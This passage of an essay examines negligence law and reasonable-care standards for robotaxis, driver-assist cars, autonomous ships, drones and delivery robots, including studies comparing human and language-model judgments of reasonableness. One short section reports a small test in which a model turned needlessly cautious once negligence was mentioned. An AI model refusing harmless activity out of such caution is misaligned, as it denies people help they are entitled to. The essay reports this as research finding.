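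Criminal negligence generally requires a much worse failure than a civil claim does, such as a gross departure from reasonable care. Neither case went to trial, so no jury considered how much attention a reasonable person pays to a system that usually drives well. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and a company that relies on them to do so can foresee that some will stop watching. The Miami jury accounted for both the driver's failure and the company's by dividing the fault. A criminal court trying only the supervisor can't assign a share of the blame to an uncharged company.

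### A ticket with no driver

Speeding tickets follow the same principle. In the summer of 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a man for speeding who said he wasn't responsible (Blyn, *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible*, 2026). His Tesla had been going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone (Carscoops, *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45*, 2026). He said Full Self-Driving was on and insisted that the officer call a supervisor, according to a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage (凤凰网, *特斯拉超速被交警拦下开罚单 司机坚称自己无辜*, 2026). Police replied that driver assistance doesn't replace the driver, who remains legally responsible.

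The police were right about the law, and they didn't need to find out whether the system had been on. But the man's complaint has some merit, because Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has refused to restore the setting for how far the car may exceed the limit. Drivers are therefore responsible for a speed they can no longer set exactly. Still, the man could have seen the speedometer and braked, as a careful driver would have at 19 mph over the limit.

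In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, who were looking for drunk drivers, saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn. The car pulled over for their lights and siren, and they spoke to a Waymo representative through its communication system. But they couldn't write a ticket for a moving violation, because there was no human driver and the form had no place for a driverless car, according to Particle News' *California police pull over driverless Waymo after illegal U-turn*. AutoSpies (2026) explains that state traffic law applied only to human drivers, so police could cite driverless cars only for parking violations.

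Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to figures quoted in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo got 577 of the tickets on one stretch of road near Pier 39, a tourist attraction. The figures don't include the reasons for the stops, but it is an obvious place for passengers to want to get out. A company that cared only about passengers' preferences might regard $115 as a reasonable price for a convenient stop, even if the car was blocking a bike lane. Waymo says it is working to improve its parking.

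### California's notices of noncompliance

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer. Under section 228.42 of the state's regulations, reproduced in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the officer records the alleged violation, its time and place, and the license plate, and confirms that the automated system was engaged. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car with its registration papers.

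The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. If the officer reasonably believed that the car's behavior presented a danger or risk of injury to others, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The officer therefore judges danger separately from whether the car broke a traffic law. An illegal U-turn on an empty street and one that makes a cyclist brake can break the same law, but only the second would normally justify a priority review. An officer can't use the form for dangerous driving that breaks no traffic law, but California's ban on unreasonable speed makes some dangerous driving illegal.

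Section 228.42 doesn't mention a fine, although some news reports call the notices tickets. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix, and that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem. A company can also lose its permit for failing to pass on a notice in time, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

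Having the DMV review traffic violations makes sense for a robotaxi fleet. A fine may persuade a human driver to be more careful, but a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a robotaxi company. A bad U-turn by one Waymo may also come from software that every other Waymo runs. The DMV can request sensor data and video to check whether it did, which a traffic court would rarely do for a human driver.

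### The safety exception

California also regulates how companies design automated driving systems. Section 228.08, as adopted in 2026, requires a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to respond to the road "in compliance with all provisions of the California Vehicle Code" and local driving ordinances. The requirement applies "except when necessary to enhance the safety of" the vehicle's occupants or other road users.

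The exception does not cover convenience or custom. A rolling stop that saves three seconds doesn't qualify, even if every passenger and most other drivers would prefer it. Keeping up with traffic at 72 mph where the limit is 65 would qualify only if the company could show that speeding was necessary for safety, and there is little evidence for that.

The DMV's exception creates hard cases because it refers to the safety of occupants "and/or" other road users. Read literally, it could cover a car that mounts the sidewalk to protect its passenger from a rear-end collision, even if the maneuver puts a pedestrian in more danger. A court that followed *Tedla v. Ellman* would count the pedestrian's risk as well as the passenger's. The DMV could sensibly read its exception the same way, since a maneuver that endangers one person more than it protects another doesn't improve safety overall.

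The certification also concerns design, so one violation doesn't prove that it was false. A company might have designed its cars to obey a sign that one of them failed to detect. Section 228.42 doesn't repeat the safety exception, so an officer who sees a car cross a solid line can issue a notice and leave the DMV to decide whether crossing it was necessary.

### Banned from the freeway

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The department said such incursions had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. It also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol cars were trying to slow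 traffic. Maxwell describes video of that incident, in which a Waymo came dangerously close to a patrol car and then apparently tried to pass.

Waymo pointed out that there was no collision or injury on Highway 101. The lack of harm would defeat a negligence claim, but a regulator can act on the risk alone. The DMV was also judging the car's own driving, without having to show that a human was careless or a better design existed. But it can act on less evidence than a court would require. When a restriction takes effect immediately, California's regulations give the company five days to request a hearing. The DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

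The repetition matters more than either incident. A careful human driver might misread a confusing set of cones once, but three cars from one company entering the same closure suggests a shared fault. A company that has already tried to fix the problem also knows that it exists.

### Judging a computer driver by the human standard

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, want the law to judge driving software much as Nilsson's lawyers did. They argue that if the software, which they call a "computer driver", drives in a way that would be negligent for a human, its manufacturer should be liable as the human would have been. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) treat avoiding negligent driving as a requirement separate from reducing total harm.

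They explain why with a hypothetical in which automated cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. If human drivers would have killed 1,000 pedestrians, the cars kill 100. Each of those 100 families can truthfully say that a careful driver would have stopped, even though the company has saved 900 lives. Courts already judge human drivers by their conduct in the crash, so someone who runs a red light and hits a cyclist can't avoid liability by pointing to forty years of safe driving.

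Koopman and Widen also doubt that overall safety figures show how well the computer drives. They imagine a fleet of automated cars with 10 percent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, where all of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking. The computer driver makes each car more dangerous than it would be with a human at the wheel, but this doesn't show up in a comparison with older cars. They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. Safety figures also depend on which roads the cars use. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

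Koopman and Widen's other statistical objection is weaker now than in 2024, when they wrote that robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each. The United States has about one road death per 74 million miles driven. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a company needs about 222 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than that average. Waymo was driving two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that rate it would cover 222 million miles in a little over two years.

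The human standard works best when a machine does something no careful person would do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month. A juror wouldn't need to understand the software to conclude that a careful driver who had just hit somebody would stay put and check.

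The main objection is that a human standard may be too low for a machine. Uber's car was traveling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the crash, which gave it about 110 m to stop. Even under the threshold model in the UN's Regulation 157, it needed only about 54 m, or half that distance. A careful human might have seen her much later on a dark road, so a company could argue that its car did no worse than a person would have.

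Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, negligence law requires a person with more than ordinary skill or knowledge to use it, and courts could treat better sensors the same way. Jurors would then compare the car with a careful driver who could see what its sensors saw. But they would need expert evidence about what the sensors detected and when, so the trial would lose some of the simplicity that makes the human standard attractive.

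### Judging it by a standard for machines

Ryan Abbott, another law professor, proposes that courts eventually compare machines with other machines. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he notes that an injured person who sues a human driver must prove negligence, but a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning that it pays even if it took reasonable care. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with safer machines could therefore face harsher rules than one that keeps its drivers. Abbott proposes that if a manufacturer can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the machine's accidents under negligence, looking at what the machine did rather than at its design.

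Abbott's second, more radical step would hold human drivers to the "reasonable computer" standard as well, once safer machines are widely available. A human who reacted exactly like Waymo's model of an attentive driver in Santa Monica could then be negligent, because the robotaxi hit the girl at a lower speed than the model predicted for such a driver. People who kept driving would in effect pay for nearly all the harm they caused. Abbott accepts this because it would encourage them to let the machine drive.

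If courts judge the machine itself, they must choose which machine counts as reasonable. If they choose the typical one, and only a few companies make them, those companies' custom becomes the standard. If those companies had all programmed their cars to roll through stop signs, doing so would count as reasonable. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to reject an industry's custom, but the court would then need another standard. If courts choose the best machine on the road, every other company is negligent whenever the leader's car would have avoided the crash, and a software update by the leader could put a rival's car below the standard overnight. An injured person would also have to show how another company's software would have handled the same few seconds, and that company would have little reason to provide it.

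## Experiments on what people and language models judge reasonable

Designers can't put every maneuver before a jury, but they could ask raters a juror's question. Raters would say whether a drive was reasonable, instead of which of two drives they preferred. Their answers would separate careful driving from careless driving, which pairwise comparisons can't do. Whether a machine trained on those answers would learn reasonable care depends on what people mean by "reasonable".

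### Between the average and the ideal

In the main experiment of *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018), 217 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk considered thirteen quantities that can matter in a lawsuit. One group estimated the average amount of each, another the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group gave the "legally reasonable" amount after reading about what jurors do. Their reading included an example in which a man leaves a can of lead paint open, a neighbor's dog eats some, and jurors compare the man's behavior with reasonable behavior.

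These are the mean answers for four of the quantities.

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Loud events a year at a football field near homes | 29.9 | 10.5 | 16.1 | 13.2 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Percent of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 12.8 | 22.2 | 31.6 | 18.5 |

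The legally reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for eleven of the thirteen quantities. Two smaller experiments, with 48 and 59 people, found the same pattern for most of twenty everyday quantities, such as hours of television a day. Tobia concludes that the idea of "reasonable" is based partly on what people do and partly on what they ought to do. Each group answered only one version, so the experiments don't show that anyone consciously works out a compromise. None of the questions was about driving.

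If people judge driving in the same way, their standard will change as other drivers' behavior changes. Suppose they think the ideal speed past a school at drop-off time is 10 mph and the average is 22 mph, and they judge a speed a third of the way from the ideal to the average, 14 mph, to be reasonable. If drivers speed up until the average is 28 mph, the speed people judge reasonable will rise to 16 mph, even though children are no easier to see.

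Some of the everyday quantities concerned illegal acts. For the amount that a person cheats on taxes, the mean answers were $605 for the average, $136 for the ideal and $247 for the legally reasonable amount. A few large answers can raise a mean, so many people may have said zero. But raters asked to name a reasonable amount of speeding would probably also give a number above zero. A designer who wants the car to obey the speed limit would have to enforce that rule separately.

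Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, repeated the experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries. In nine countries, the median reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85 percent of the 33 questions. In India this was true for only 30 percent, about what chance would produce. The Indian data may be unreliable, because some of the answers were strange. For example, the ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren was higher than the average one.

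The amounts people considered reasonable varied a lot between countries. The median reasonable number of loud events was 20 a year in Italy and 10 in the United States, and Germans wanted 48 hours' notice from a landlord while Americans wanted 24. Even if people judge reasonableness in much the same way everywhere, they may still disagree about how fast a car should pass a school.

### Custom and cost

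Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested what changes people's verdicts on negligence. Ninety-nine US residents read about accidents in which the defendant had skipped a precaution. They were told whether 90 percent or 10 percent of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution, and whether it was worth its cost under Judge Hand's formula. On a 21-point scale, they rated skipping a common precaution 4.98 points more negligent than skipping a rare one. They rated skipping a precaution that was worth its cost only 1.1 points more negligent than skipping one that wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

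The wording may have contributed to this result. Participants read that negligence is the lack of "ordinary care", which, as Tobia and colleagues note, sounds like a reference to custom. But real jury instructions use similar language and rarely mention Hand's formula. Training also makes a difference. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all applied the economic standard.

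The weight that Jaeger's participants gave to custom is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn reasonable care from lay raters. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court held that custom does not settle what care requires. A rater who knows that most drivers roll through stop signs would probably excuse a car that does the same, even at a junction where a full stop is worth the three seconds it takes. But jurors are lay people too, and if they weigh custom as Jaeger's participants did, raters' answers may predict verdicts quite well, including verdicts that a law professor would consider wrong.

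### Language models in place of people

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, and engineers already use language models to label some driving data. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated Jaeger's experiment on seven language models. Each model judged four accidents as each of 99 invented people, who were described by details such as age, politics and personality. Each accident was judged in a new session, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Arbel then repeated the experiment without the invented people, for a planned total of 5,544 judgments across both runs.

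The table shows how many points the negligence score changed when the skipped precaution was common instead of rare, and when it was worth its cost instead of too expensive.

| Who judged | Effect of custom | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants | 4.98 | 1.1 |
| Models playing invented people | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models answering as themselves | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Like the human participants, the models gave more weight to custom than to cost, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reversed the order when playing invented people. But the models exaggerated both effects. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. An engineer could use them to find which features of a scene affect judgments of care, but would need data from people to estimate the size of each effect.

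Jaeger's results might also have been in the models' training data. Arbel replies that no session has access to the version of a story used in another, and that a model repeating legal textbooks would have favored cost. These replies address some concerns well, but a model that had learned Jaeger's finding could apply it in each session separately.

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people Tobia's thirteen questions and twelve new ones. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal. The models' answers often fell within the range of human answers but usually varied much less. For example, most models answered that a landlord should give exactly 24 hours' notice.

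One of the larger gaps between people's and models' answers concerned vehicle safety. The median person thought it reasonable for a carmaker to spend 15 percent of its profits on additional safety features, while the median model answer was 5 percent. The models' answers may reflect better information about what carmakers actually spend, but information about custom doesn't establish what reasonable care requires.

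Patel and colleagues see signs that the models favor companies and governments. The median model answer allowed an employer to bar a former employee for 12 months from working for competitors, compared with six months for people, and allowed 90 days of immigration detention before deportation, compared with 10 days for people. Across all questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of respondents who were older, white, male or more educated. The researchers told the models to answer without reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

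Patel and colleagues asked each model every question twenty times, but twenty answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from twenty people. If human raters split evenly over a maneuver, the designer learns that it is contentious, but a panel of models might agree on it, and the designer would then miss the dispute.

### Careful advice from models

A model that can predict what people consider negligent may still give careless advice. One small project tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, all since replaced by newer models. In each of five invented scenarios, a user described a situation or a plan, such as throwing bags of broken glass into the dumpster behind an apartment building. The user then asked either for the model's opinion or for an answer based only on the law of negligence. Each model answered each version about 100 times, and each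 answer was scored from 1 to 5 on how approving it was.

Mentioning negligence lowered the scores by 0.58 points on average. The change was largest for Claude's advice about the broken glass, where the average score fell from 4 to 1. Claude could recognize that sanitation workers might cut themselves, but it overlooked them when the user just wanted an opinion and there was no legal prompt. Pedestrians are in much the same position when a robotaxi company asks only its passengers for ratings.

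Grok largely approved a plan to patch a friend's leaking roof by hammering new shingles over the old ones, even when the user asked about negligence. The project's author considered the plan clearly negligent.

This evidence is weak. The author wrote all five scenarios and decided the right answers, and Claude did much of the scoring, including for its own answers. Asking about legal liability may also make a model cautious even when caution isn't justified. Once negligence came up, Gemini consistently advised a high-school football player against throwing a ball to a young fan, although the author thought the throw was mostly acceptable. The project tested only written advice, so it can't show how a model would drive.

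### The same crash with a human driver

People may judge the same driving differently when they know a machine was responsible. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports data from 967 trial judges. In one experiment, a taxi hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking and texting. Half of the judges read that sunlight reflecting off a building had interfered with the sensors of an autonomous taxi, and the other half read that it had distracted a human driver. On average, the judges assigned 52 percent of the fault to the autonomous taxi and 43 percent to the human-driven one, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

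A difference of nine percentage points can decide whether the pedestrian gets any compensation, because in many American states an injured person who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. By the judges' average answers, she would bear 48 percent of the fault if a machine was driving and could recover about half of her losses, but she would bear 57 percent if a human was driving and recover nothing.

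Studies of the public have found a similar double standard. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers however difficult the situation was, although difficulty affected how much they blamed each. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, participants generally judged the same action in a road-accident dilemma more permissible from a human driver than from a machine, possibly because people can easily imagine being the human driver and having a split second to decide.

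Other experiments seem to contradict this. An international team described fatal crashes of semi-autonomous cars to 5,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. The University of Exeter's *Public blame accidents on drivers more than their automated cars* reports that the participants blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes.

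Most of the conflict arises because the experiments made different comparisons. The judges considered the same failure in a taxi with a human driver and in one without. The 5,000 respondents divided the blame between a machine and a human in the same car who could have corrected it. Someone can be stricter with machines than with people and still expect a supervising human to catch the machine's errors. That expectation can be unfair, because drivers have difficulty taking over immediately when the automation fails (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*).

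The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study that also concerned cars with a supervising human, but its participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. The Exeter result may differ because it applies to crashes where the human had also made a mistake. Participants may also blame the driver less when they can blame the manufacturer separately.

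*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* treats the judges' stricter standard as a bias, because the accidents were identical. But a reflection that fools one robotaxi's sensors may fool the whole fleet, and the company could have tested for it, whereas a reflection that distracts one human driver is little evidence of how other drivers would react. A judge who reasons this way is assessing the company's care as well as the taxi's driving. A designer who only wants to know how the car should drive could avoid the issue by not telling raters who is driving.

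### Asking raters about care

Small changes in a question's wording can change people's answers. In Tobia's experiment, one group thought it reasonable for a carmaker to spend 31.6 percent of its profits on extra safety features, while another group, asked what was legally reasonable, said 18.5 percent. Each group had only about 54 people, so some of that gap may be chance. A much larger trial by South Korean researchers, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, ended in March 2026. In it, 4,200 participants judged fault and damages in legal terms, and another 2,000 answered in everyday language about "responsibility". Comparing the two groups should show how much the legal vocabulary affects people's judgments.

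The definition that raters receive can also merge traffic rules with reasonable care. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt for sorting a model's answers into reasonable, neutral and unreasonable. The prompt defines a reasonable person as someone who acts with ordinary prudence, considers the safety of others and "follows the law". Anna Tedla was unreasonable by that definition because she walked on the unlawful side of the highway to avoid heavier traffic, yet the court excused her. A designer could separately record whether the car broke a traffic rule, whether it drove carefully, and whether the rater liked the drive, instead of using a single total like Waymo's.

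Raters should also not know how the drive ended. Tobia and colleagues describe a 1996 study of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Mock jurors judged therapists who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. Of the jurors who learned that the patient had later become violent, 24 percent found the therapist negligent, compared with 9 percent of those who learned nothing about the outcome and 6 percent of those who learned that there had been no violence.

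If the effect were as large for driving, raters who saw a crash would call the driving negligent nearly three times as often as raters whose video stopped beforehand. Waymo's raters see what happens after the car's decision. A designer could instead stop the video at the moment of decision and use a simulator to check for collisions. Showing half of the raters the full video and the rest the shortened one would measure the bias directly.

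In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 participants blamed each party about as much for severe crashes as for minor ones, except the government, which they blamed more for severe ones. All of them knew that a crash had happened, so the study compared two bad outcomes and couldn't test how much knowing about a bad outcome affects blame.

Some psychologists defend judging by results, because punishing people for bad outcomes can teach them to be more careful. A robotaxi company has less need to learn this way, since it can estimate the danger of a maneuver from thousands of similar trips instead of one unlucky trip. Hiding the outcome from the people judging would not remove the influence of custom. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes that without such biases, the idea of reasonableness would still combine what people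 do with what they should do.

The choice of raters should reflect who bears the risk. A panel for a school street could include parents, cyclists and people who don't drive, as well as passengers. Raters should also come from the area where the car will operate, given how much the amounts people judged reasonable varied between countries.

Raters could also deliberate, as jurors do. Discussion can expose a missed danger, but it can also sway people, as it did in the mock juries and the British workshops. So raters could score a drive alone, discuss it, and score it again, and the designer could keep both scores. Doing this for every training clip would be far too expensive, but it could work for a few hundred difficult scenes.

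## Robots, ships and drones

Few jurors or raters have steered a ship, so they can't judge from experience whether someone handled one carefully. Maritime law instead measures care by what skilled sailors do. Drone pilots work under numerical limits and a general ban on carelessness, while delivery and household robots have few rules.

### Good seamanship

Ships on the high seas follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as the COLREGs. When two powered ships are crossing and could collide, the one with the other on its right must give way. The other, called the stand-on ship, must hold its course and speed. It may act if the first ship plainly isn't giving way, and it must act once the first ship can no longer prevent the collision alone.

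Rule 2, reprinted in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, qualifies the other rules in two ways. Obeying them does not excuse a captain who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and a captain may depart from them when special circumstances make that necessary "to avoid immediate danger". On American roads, similar qualifications come from court decisions on negligence and excused violations, but at sea they are part of the traffic code itself.

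Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, explains that the exception lets a stand-on ship break its duties only as a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision. Good seamanship covers much more than this. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Good Seamanship* (1937) defines it as following "the recognized practice of skilled seamen", and applies it to the conduct that led to the danger as well as to the escape from it. The benchmark drivers used for cars leave out that earlier conduct. Because the seamen must be skilled, following common custom is also not enough to show good seamanship.

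### Turning seamanship into software

A ship that must give way has to take "early and substantial action". The COLREGs don't define "early" in miles or minutes, or "substantial" in degrees, as Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, points out. The two also depend on each other. Suppose two ships, each making 15 knots, are on course to collide at right angles. If the give-way ship turns right by an angle *θ* when the other is a distance *R* away, and we ignore the time the turn takes, the closest they come is

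$$d = R \sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

Porathe quotes a general guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body, that ships should try to pass at least 2 nautical miles apart in the open sea. The give-way ship can keep this distance in several ways.

| Distance when the ship turns | Time left before collision | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | 28 minutes | 23° |
| 6 nautical miles | 17 minutes | 39° |
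| 4 nautical miles | 11 minutes | 60° |
| 3 nautical miles | 8 minutes | 84° |

Turning early is clearly better on an empty sea, but in a crowded strait the same turn might put the ship in a third vessel's path, and a 2-mile gap may be impossible.

Porathe opposes putting such numbers into the COLREGs, because they would make the text very long and still not cover every situation. The numbers would go into the software instead, and programmers could derive them from tracking data on how far apart ships in a given area usually keep. But tracking data record bad habits along with good seamanship. Porathe notes that in many parts of the world ships regularly sail in fog so thick that the crew can't see their own bow. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør tend to keep out of everyone's way, even though the COLREGs would sometimes have them hold their course. Software trained on such data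 would learn both habits, so someone with a sailor's judgment would have to separate the good from the dangerous.

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), Krasowski and Althoff wrote traffic rules for ships into the software. They used temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "hold this course until the other ship turns". An emergency rule for last-minute maneuvers ranks above the duties to give way, which rank above the duty to hold course. At each step the software works out which maneuvers comply, and the learning system can choose only among those. In simulated encounters it always complied and never collided. Systems whose training took the rules into account without enforcing them often broke the rules and collided. This suggests that a penalty in a rater's score may not be enough to keep a car lawful.

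However, the guarantee covers only the rules as the researchers formalized them. They left out the rule on safe speed because their model of the ship already capped its speed. Under the COLREGs, a safe speed depends on visibility, traffic, sea conditions and the ship's stopping distance, so a fixed cap leaves out much of what a careful captain would consider. They also limited the encounters to two ships. With three ships, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third, and the COLREGs don't resolve the conflict.

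Good seamanship matters most when another ship breaks the rules. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) tested simulated ships in 2,000 encounters with one other vessel. The simulated ships followed the rules in more than 90 percent of cases, but about 3 to 4 percent of the encounters ended in a collision because the other vessel did not react as the rules required.

Some designers treat vague terms as matters of degree instead of fixing a threshold. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a system that uses fuzzy logic to turn distance, speed and maneuverability into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". The advice doesn't change suddenly at an arbitrary distance, but an engineer still has to choose how it varies with distance. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles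 in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, lists interpreting the COLREGs and turning them into algorithms as continuing challenges.

Porathe suggests that a computer tracking distant traffic might predict a close encounter hours before a human would, and make a turn that puzzles the officers on nearby ships. As long as people steer most ships, careful navigation includes being predictable, so Porathe proposes that ships under computer control show a purple light.

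### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. It took effect on July 1 but is not mandatory. The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

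The text, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), sets the same kind of minimum as Britain's draft principles for cars. An autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and has no privilege over conventional ships. It should comply with the COLREGs, including their requirement of good seamanship, but the chapter on navigation doesn't quantify the COLREGs' terms "early" and "substantial". The chapter adds that avoiding one collision should not create another situation with intolerable risk.

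A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, which makes an autonomous ship legally closer to a car with driver assistance than to a robotaxi. The master may work from a control center ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. After a collision, a court could ask what a skilled master would have done with the same information. The code calls for "ample time" to understand the situation before taking over. In the crossing example, an alert at 3 miles leaves about eight minutes, which is far more than a Tesla driver gets but may be short for someone supervising from another country.

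### Drones

American drone law sets more numerical limits. The federal rules for drones under 55 pounds, in eCFR's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, cap speed at 100 mph and height at 400 feet, with an exception near tall structures. Pilots need permission from air traffic control to enter the controlled airspace around many airports. They may not fly over people who aren't involved in the flight, unless those people are under suitable cover or the operation meets extra safety requirements. Software can enforce the speed, height and airspace limits without any judgment about reasonable care.

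The same rules prohibit "careless or reckless" flying that puts other people or their property in danger. A drone going 60 mph at head height beside a playground may be within every numerical limit, but its pilot is plainly careless. The height limit is also the same for drones that pose very different dangers. Without air resistance, any drone that fell from 400 feet would land at about 109 mph, but a 50-pound drone would hit with a hundred times the energy of a half-pound one. A careful pilot would keep the heavier drone much farther from a crowd.

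The ban applies even if nobody is hurt, and regardless of what the customer wants. A couple may want their wedding photographer to fly a drone low and fast beside the guests, but their approval wouldn't make the flight careful.

In an emergency that requires immediate action, a drone pilot may depart from any of the rules, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must report the departure if the regulator asks. For example, if a helicopter appears and the drone can avoid it only by climbing, the pilot may exceed 400 feet but should then come back down. This exception closely resembles Rule 2 at sea, and a designer could program a similar one.

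These rules don't apply directly to the software's conduct, though. A human pilot is responsible for each flight, must be able to direct the drone, and may not operate more than one at a time. The rules also exclude air carriers, a category that can include large drone-delivery companies. A similar ban in the eCFR's *Careless or reckless operation* covers aircraft more generally.

### Delivery robots and people who can't step aside

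On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter on a sidewalk in West Hollywood, California, when he came across a delivery robot. Chaney said the robot kept blocking him. When he got past, it cut him off and stopped, his scooter hit it, and it then backed into him, according to ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). The robot's operator, Serve Robotics, said the robot "came to a full stop after attempting to cede the right of ...", according to Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025).

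The accounts conflict over whether the robot backed into him, but otherwise both could be true. When a car's software can't handle a situation, the car can usually stop, and people can go around it. On a sidewalk, a stopped robot may be the hazard. If a robot 2 feet wide stops at the edge of a 5-foot sidewalk, it leaves 3 feet, enough for most wheelchairs. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 18 inches on each side, enough for someone walking but not for a wheelchair. In an earlier incident, a robot stopped on a curb cut, the small ramp between sidewalk and street, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the road.

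States and cities write their own rules for these machines. A 2019 Texas law, for example, limited delivery robots to 10 mph in pedestrian areas, required them to yield to pedestrians, and barred them from unreasonably obstructing pedestrians. The speed limit would not have helped Chaney. The ban on unreasonable obstruction comes closer to a duty of care, but it does not specify whether a robot must move aside for a scooter or may simply stop.

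A 1964 decision by Britain's House of Lords suggests an answer. A blind man had tripped over a long-handled tool that workmen had laid across a pavement to guard a trench. The barrier was adequate for people who could see it, but his white stick passed over it. The judges held the electricity board liable because blind people regularly walk alone in cities and the workmen should have expected one. A robot company can also expect blind pedestrians, as well as people who use wheelchairs. A careful robot would therefore move to the edge before a scooter reached it, keep off curb cuts, make enough noise for a blind person to notice, and check behind itself before reversing.

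Waiting ten seconds is a small burden, about 6 cents at the $20 an hour used earlier for a driver's time. But the customer who rates the delivery sees only that the food came late. Raters who can walk might also consider a full stop polite, so a panel that judges these robots should include people who use wheelchairs or white canes.

Public opinion may not protect them either. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that the video of Chaney's collision drew more than 26 million views and a backlash against the company, but also hateful attacks on Chaney. Residents can at least object collectively. In Chicago, at least 3,600 people signed a petition to ban sidewalk robots, and an alderman has refused to allow them, according to 404 Media's *Delivery robot drives through bus stop*.

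### Robots at home

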